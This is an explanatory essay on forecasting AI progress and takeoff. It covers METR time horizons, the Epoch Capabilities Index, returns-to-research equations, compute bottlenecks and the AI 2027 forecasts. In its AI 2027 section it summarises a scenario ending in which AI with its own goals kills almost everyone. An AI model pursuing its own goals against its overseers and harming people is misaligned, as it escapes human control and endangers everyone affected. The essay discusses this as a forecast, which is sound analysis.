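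METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and shows when each rate would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

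| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Yearly growth | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Original long-run trend | 3.3 times | Early 2030 |
| 135 days | 2025 models, as of August | 6.5 times | End of 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10 times | Mid-2028 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, version 1.1 | 17 times | April 2028 |

The dates span about two years. Cotra had to choose between such rates in January 2026, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Like many of Todd's estimates, this fell between the old trend and the new one. Cotra put a 60% chance on 15 to 40 hours. By March the forecast already seemed much too conservative to Cotra, and a horizon of one work week (40 hours) by November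 is at the very top of that range.

A straight line also assumes that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without this assumption. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This makes growth in the horizons of earlier models a poor guide to later progress. For longer tasks, the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line, so this matters less for trends fitted only to recent models.

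### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks stop being useful once AI systems score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The method estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every test, choosing the values that best fit all the results. In a simple version, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the test's difficulty.

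Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4, an easy test has a difficulty of 0, and a hard one has a difficulty of 3.

| Model | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| New | 4 | 98% | 73% |

On the easy test, the new model scores only ten points higher than the middle one, so progress seems to be ending. On the hard test, it scores 46 points higher. The middle model's scores are informative on both tests, so they can be used to link the tests on a combined scale, which shows two equal steps between the models. Researchers can keep adding harder tests to the scale as long as some models have scores on both old and new ones. The scale can also include models that have no test in common.

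Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the ECI combines 37 benchmarks and that Epoch sees a faster trend since early 2024. METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. This is some evidence that the acceleration is real, but it is limited because both measures rely on tasks that are easy to score, and AI companies train on similar tasks.

The ECI has no natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160, and a straight line on the index depends partly on the choice of curve. Models with similar ECI scores can also differ in ways that matter to an employer. Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), and none met the standard it expects of employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra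 roughly tie on the ECI, but Fable scored 17 percentage points higher on Epoch's tasks.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months, whereas an estimate on Epoch's scale put Mythos on the existing trend. Todd suspected that Anthropic's version includes more coding, but a commenter pointed out that both results come from the same Anthropic data. Todd also suggested that Anthropic had been behind and caught up. This explanation fits better, because Mythos could then be a large advance for the company while staying on trend for the field.

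The same few data points can also fit different trend lines. METR used Anthropic's index in estimating that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points quite well. The two readings lead to increasingly different forecasts, because a jump happens once while a steeper slope keeps bringing later dates closer.

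### Whether the horizon will speed up or slow down

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Todd gives the usual argument that an AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks should be able to manage tasks of several months too. A commenter objects that people do not develop this way, since a junior programmer who becomes good at multi-week tasks is not automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project for years. The objection shows that longer projects need extra skills, but AI might still learn them quickly.

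Current data can hardly settle whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. For example, one forecaster might think every doubling takes four months, while another thinks the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |

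The forecasters differ by about five weeks after three doublings, which is less than the error in a single measurement, and by almost four years after 20. Under the second forecaster's assumptions, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, so the pattern must stop holding at some point.

Data can rule out particular curves, however. The *AI 2027* scenario included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. When METR measured GPT-5 at 25 minutes that August, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right, since even the Mythos preview, measured in May 2026, reached only about three hours. But going from 25 minutes to three hours in nine months takes nearly three doublings, much faster than the original trend of one doubling every seven months. The evidence counts against *AI 2027*'s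 dates but doesn't show that growth will stay exponential.

There is also reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can increase that amount fiftyfold by diverting computing power from other uses, but once the share reaches half, the amount can grow only about as fast as the company's total. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 shows little sign of this yet.

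Whitfill and colleagues project that if computing power grows more slowly, time horizons will too. Both have grown exponentially since 2019, and in their model the two growth rates are proportional. If companies took twice as long to double their computing power, the horizon would also take twice as long to double. In the table of dates above, a 3.6-month doubling time would become 7.2 months, and the 2,000-hour horizon would move from mid-2028 to 2030. This projection would be too pessimistic if AI begins to improve algorithms so quickly that extra chips matter less. It is still a useful check on straight-line forecasts, which depend on chip spending continuing to grow as it has.

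### From task length to a milestone

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not give a date for AGI, because someone still has to decide how long a horizon the milestone requires. For an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had required an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

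If the 80% horizon starts at three hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it reaches one working year in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was about a year earlier, in mid-2028, so the simulation behind it depends on progress speeding up along the way.

A horizon measured on software may not apply to other work. METR (2026) found horizons of similar length in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A forecaster who wants a date for all cognitive work therefore needs to know how fast AI is improving on the kinds of task where its progress is slowest. METR also tends to create tasks that AI cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, so its task set is more likely to show fast progress than a random sample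 of work.

### Benchmarks compared with work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer and technologist Ramez Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success. Naam found that these horizons were far longer than OpenAI's and Google's own results on how AI performs inside the companies.

| Benchmark or forecast horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
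|---|---|---|
| Same model, converted from ECI | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Leading models on 1 September, converted from ECI | 133 times | 177 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The converted horizon for the leading models was 26.7 hours, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

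The workplace data measure something different from METR's tests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents and estimates whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have taken, but nobody timed a person doing the same work. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so the horizon depends heavily on whether such successes count.

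OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), supplied the figures that Naam used. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports the follow-up's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, which a single task length conceals. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

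Naam responds to three objections. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure. The rough conversion does add error. Todd used a similar conversion to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos, and METR then measured about three hours. But an error of that size would explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the leading models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself.

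The third objection, that some workplace tasks are impossible, is more serious. METR's times come mostly from tasks that people have completed, while researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information available. If 15% of requests were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, this alone would make the measured 80% horizon about five times shorter. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less, and the roughly twentyfold gap there suggests that much of the difference is real.

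Other evidence also points to a real gap. METR's November update included more open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

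Timelines depend more on whether the gap between workplace and benchmark horizons is growing than on how large it is. If workplace horizons stay 33 times shorter, they are about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest pace. If they grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, as Naam argues, the delay gets longer every year. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence of slower growth, especially because OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents harder and longer tasks, which can keep success rates flat even as the agents improve.

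## Growth equations and why small differences change the shape of takeoff

Past trends show how fast AI has improved, but not whether the pace will change once AI does the research itself. To work that out, forecasters use economists' equations for how research produces new technology. In these equations, the shape of takeoff depends largely on one number, r, which measures how much progress a given increase in research produces. If r is slightly below 1, progress gradually slows, but if it is slightly above 1, progress speeds up until something outside the equations stops it. Published estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1.

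### The feedback loop and its three regimes

In this loop, research effort produces better software, meaning algorithms, training data and code that improve AI without more or better chips. Once AI can do the research, better software also increases the number of researchers. If a new method lets a model run on half the computing power, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips and have them all work on the next improvement.

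This workforce could number in the millions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies now employ.

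Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The standard equation includes both effects:

Growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ / (software level)^β

Here λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to the software level, so the equation becomes:

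Growth rate of software = constant × (software level)^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. Forecasters usually express this comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

The arithmetic is easiest when λ is 1. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). At r = 1, the work and the number of researchers both double, so each doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

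| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 2.4 years | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is below 1, software still reaches that gain, but growth keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, 4.6 years at r = 1.2 and 2.4 years at r = 1.5. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the equation stops describing reality, and their forecast concerns the acceleration before it.

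### What the estimates of r show

The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used historical data on three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, and the third only just excludes them.

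Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gave λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.4, each doubling would take 82% as long as the one before, and reaching that tenfold speed would take about 23 months. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β.

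The estimated λ of 1.40 is itself a reason for caution. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and large teams are hard to coordinate. The estimate may be high because something else grew along with the workforce, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and that this would make r look too high. Some advances, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale than at small scale, so they might have achieved little if the stock of chips had stayed fixed.

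Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its initial training and better software that lets it use tools. Counting researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each area, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Even a perfect historical estimate might not apply to an explosion, because economists have tested these equations on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists returns to research outside steady growth among the quantities still to be measured.

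The equation also treats all research effort as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. This correction could make takeoff slower, because millions of mediocre AI researchers may be worth much less than the simple loop implies. It could also make takeoff faster, because making each AI researcher more talented may help much more than adding copies.

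### Experiments need computing power

The simple loop ignores that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most may end up waiting to run experiments. It is unclear how far better thinking, such as choosing more carefully what to test, can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. They derive what an explosion would require at each value of σ.

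| Substitution between labour and compute | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | r above 1, as in the simple loop |
| Intermediate (σ equal to 1) | r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1 |
| Hard (σ below 1) | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

The intermediate case already changes the conclusion. Ho and Whitfill consider a version in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third. This cuts returns to about a third, lowering the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. In the hard case, Whitfill and Wu consider an explosion implausible because it would require ideas to get easier to find, and if they did, even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause one.

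The estimate of σ is based on how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted strongly towards it, as they would if the two were good substitutes. The resulting estimate was 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

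Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Testing a model close to the state of the art takes more compute as the leading models grow, so each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

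The same 27 observations, one per company per year, therefore support opposite conclusions. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute. They assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Neither estimate is a reliable measurement of how strong the bottleneck is.

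Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute experiments need, so progress could keep accelerating on the same chips. This argument works for experiments of a fixed difficulty. Better algorithms help much less if researchers need to test ideas at the scale of the best current model, because the same advances also go into making that model more powerful. A better way around the bottleneck would be to learn more from small experiments. If AI researchers could reliably predict results from runs a thousandth of the size, a company could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues think such improvements are plausible but say nobody has the data to settle the question.

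Even a firm compute bottleneck could allow a large acceleration. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other (σ of about 0.83). With unlimited AI labour and today's chips, software would progress about 30 times as fast, so ten years of progress would take four months. Most people would call that takeoff explosive, although it would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense because growth would never become infinite.

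The stock of chips might also grow as AI improves chip design and manufacturing, which would add a second loop. If AI did all the research in both fields, their returns would add up. Software with an r of 0.8 and hardware with an r of 0.5 would each slow down alone, but their combined r would be 1.3. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) studies loops that include both fields. According to Chan and colleagues, it derives conditions under which research labour and economic output would reach infinity in finite time, and finds that fast enough automation could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The hardware loop is slower, however, because new chips and factories usually take years to build.

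### Each turn of the loop takes time

An improvement cannot help with further research until someone has built it into a working system. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The simple equation has no term for this delay, so every gain feeds back instantly.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. If the generation time stays above some minimum, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite gain, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

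Ord illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, growth becomes exponential after the first few doublings, though speed still increases sixteenfold each year.

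Ord thinks a real takeoff could follow a similar path. Growth would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI took over, settle at a much faster exponential pace once the loop could not get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit. A forecaster who saw only the speed-up might mistake it for the start of hyperbolic growth.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when there is a delay. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed delay to Chan and colleagues' equation and proved that it prevents infinite growth for any value of r. But if r is above 1, the growth rate still keeps rising. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.4, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months, for example from 10 to 20 to 40. It would make little difference to a government that this curve never reaches infinity.

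Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though they do not know how far this could go. The loop may also extend beyond a single company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organisations share improvements, the field can accelerate itself even if no company could do so alone. Measuring the loop inside one company could therefore underestimate it.

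### How early data could reveal an explosion

Governments and companies would like to notice an explosion while they can still respond, but the regimes look alike at first. In the six-month example above, two doublings take about 13 months at r = 0.8, 12 months at r = 1.0 and 11 months at r = 1.2. Measurements of AI progress are rarely precise enough to detect such differences.

Li and colleagues calculated how quickly an ideal observer could tell steady exponential growth from an explosion. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies software quality by the same factor. If r is above 1, the improvements arrive faster and faster. Randomness does not change the threshold of r = 1, but it makes the date of the explosion uncertain. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the starting pace and exactly how strong any acceleration would be.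 After a set number of improvements, the observer decides which kind of growth is happening, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

The table uses Chan and colleagues' central estimates and gives times in months. "Explosion" means the date at which the model reaches infinity.

| Gain from each improvement | Average wait for explosion | 90% range | Improvements needed for a verdict | Average wait for verdict | Average time left |
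|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer can detect the explosion with most of the time still remaining if progress consists of many small steps, but only days or weeks before the end if it consists of a few large leaps. Genewein and colleagues note that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes, which suggests that the upper rows are closer to the truth. But outsiders cannot observe those changes. They mostly see new models every few months, so their data look more like the lower rows.

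A real observer would also do worse than the ideal one. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, but do not prove, that not knowing the starting pace would raise the number of improvements needed to detect acceleration by about 60%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably.

A more basic problem, according to Ord, is that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude growth to infinity without assuming a particular equation, because the outcome depends on the whole future course of the curve. For example, if AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would never become infinite, though many people would conclude from the first three months that a hyperbola had begun. Ord still counts rising returns as some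 evidence for an explosion, and recommends that companies report their generation times as well.

The choice of measure can also mislead. The shrinking doubling times in the previous section imply an infinite time horizon, but that would not have to mean infinite intelligence. METR's time horizon would become infinite if AI could complete every task of the kind in METR's tests, however long. Ord points out that such an AI would be perfectly reliable at those tasks but could still be worse than people at learning or creative work.

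Uncertainty about r also makes dates hard to forecast. Li and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to the first of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.73 to 2.09, and got a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait from full automation to the explosion is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The mean wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. These figures are meant as an illustration, but they show why a forecaster using such a model should report the whole distribution and not a mean date.

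Waiting for proof would also be risky. A government might need twelve months to respond and want a 95% chance of being ready in time. In the row of the table where each improvement doubles software quality, it would have to start while doublings still took about 5.6 months. The example begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late to have that 95% chance.

### Whether accelerating growth would last

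In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was a little over eight billion.

The forecast did quite well at first. On a hyperbola, a quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, 67 years before the predicted date, so the curve implied about 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in 2010. The actual figures were about 5.6 billion and 7 billion. For centuries, a larger population had tended to grow faster, but this relationship broke down as birth rates fell. Nobody could have seen the change in two millennia of data, because it had barely begun. Estimates of r rest on a much shorter record, and forecasters have to extend them to a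 world where AI does all the research, which nobody has observed.

The philosopher David Thorstad has made a related objection to forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad's 2024 paper for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They add that in finite systems, obstacles usually slow growth long before it approaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, since computing has physical limits. Ord lists several limits that might apply sooner, such as the best performance possible with silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data on skills that people rarely write down.

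Ord replies that a model can be useful without holding forever. Supporters of hyperbolic models claim only that the curve might fit for a while, and a short period could cover an enormous range of capability. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling of software efficiency. If the first doubling takes six months, the sixth and seventh take just under three months each, and later ones get longer again. Ten doublings then take 3.2 years, compared with 2.2 years if r had stayed at 1.5 and five years with steady exponential growth. Software still becomes about a thousand times as efficient, but progress never gets much more than twice as fast as at the start. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against forecasts that need many more doublings at an ever-increasing pace, but weaker against forecasts of a brief but important acceleration.

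In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam doubts that even a brief runaway is likely soon. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed even to stop progress from slowing. His estimate is more pessimistic than even the compute-adjusted ones above, where an r of 0.4 to 0.6 would need to grow only by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.5 to reach 1. The comparison is rough, because his measure of the loop's strength may not correspond exactly to r. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

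Modellers can reply that the loop will get stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. A later section examines evidence from inside AI companies about the loop's current strength. But more automation would not fully answer Naam, whose scepticism extends to fully autonomous AI research. If returns to research are low enough, even complete automation would produce a large one-time increase in speed followed by a slowdown.

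Better data could narrow this disagreement. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, including one that would randomly assign computing budgets to research teams. If teams with small budgets made nearly as much progress as teams with large ones, compute would be a weak bottleneck, and estimates of r from the simple loop would become more credible.

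## Simulations that give probabilities for dates and speeds

A forecaster who puts one guess for each input into a growth model gets one date. To get probabilities, forecasters use the Monte Carlo method, in which they run the model thousands of times and draw each uncertain input at random from a probability distribution. If 30% of the runs reach a milestone by 2030, the model gives a 30% probability of reaching it by then.

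For example, suppose a milestone requires two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years. The table shows the total years for each of the nine equally likely combinations.

| | Second takes 1 year | Second takes 2 years | Second takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takes 1 year | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| First takes 2 years | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| First takes 10 years | 11 | 12 | 20 |

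The median of these totals is 11 years. A forecaster who ran the model once, using the median for each step, would get 2 + 2 = 4 years. The results differ because a single slow step makes the total long, and five of the nine combinations include at least one. The median also depends on whether the inputs vary together. If the same obstacle would delay both steps equally, the only possible totals are 2, 4 and 20 years, and the median is 4.

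Two earlier models shaped the current ones. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when that much computation would be available. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over the tasks of AI research, and it predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

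### AI 2027 as a story and as a set of forecasts

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind, on 3 April 2025. It tells a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence and was released with numerical forecasts.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain nearly automates its coding in early 2027, and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's AI then takes over the rest of the company's research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AI with its own goals kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds AI that turns out to be safe, though nobody could be sure of this beforehand.

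The numerical forecasts covered computing power, security, the goals AI might have, timelines and takeoff. In the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic predicted when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. An SC matches a company's best engineer at any coding task and works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for each of its human engineers. One of their models extrapolated METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added the time needed to close seven gaps, such as handling large codebases. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also took part. The table gives the medians and 80% intervals from April 2025.

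| Basis of the SC forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

Every overall median was later than the story's date. Lifland explained in the AXRP interview that the team produced the timelines and takeoff forecasts fairly late, when moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones, but otherwise the team used the two forecasts mainly to explain its reasoning.

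### Why readers took 2027 for the median

When Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland began work on AI 2027 in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The post's author, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to be more engaging, had a later median and suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

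*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* points out that a footnote on the story's front page described the scenario as roughly the authors' mode, with their medians somewhat later. Many readers missed the footnote or didn't know the difference between a mode and a median, and the year in the title makes it easy to confuse the two.

The AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists several errors in press coverage. Articles in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several newspapers also reported the date on the group's new website as Kokotajlo's view, but it came from Lifland's inputs. The clarification separates three figures for each milestone: the most likely year, the median of all the simulations, and the result of a single run with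 every input at its median. The last two can be years apart, as the two-step example shows.

A mode is also harder to define for a story than for a date. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An author who always chose the most likely next event would write three uneventful years, even though the chance of at least one extraordinary event in those 36 months is about 67%. The authors therefore tried to choose the most likely course for major developments, such as the speed of takeoff, and filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

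### The main criticism of the original model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. It focused on the assumption that METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Lifland gave this a probability of 45%, and in those runs each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after:

Time to infinity = first doubling time / (1 − d)

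Here d is the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the time horizon reaches infinity in 45 months, even without counting any speedup from AI contributing to its own development. The present time horizon does not appear in the formula. Titotal objected that the horizon would therefore reach infinity on the same date if AI could currently manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones.

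AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that a forecaster who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do. This is reasonable, but it requires the forecaster to know how the difficulty changes as AI becomes more capable. Lifland tried to estimate this from experience of coding projects. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested a d (the ratio of each doubling time to the one before) of 0.93, while comparing weeks with years suggested 0.7. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after about six years at 0.93 and after 17 months at 0.7. The group chose a median of 0.92 for its next model.

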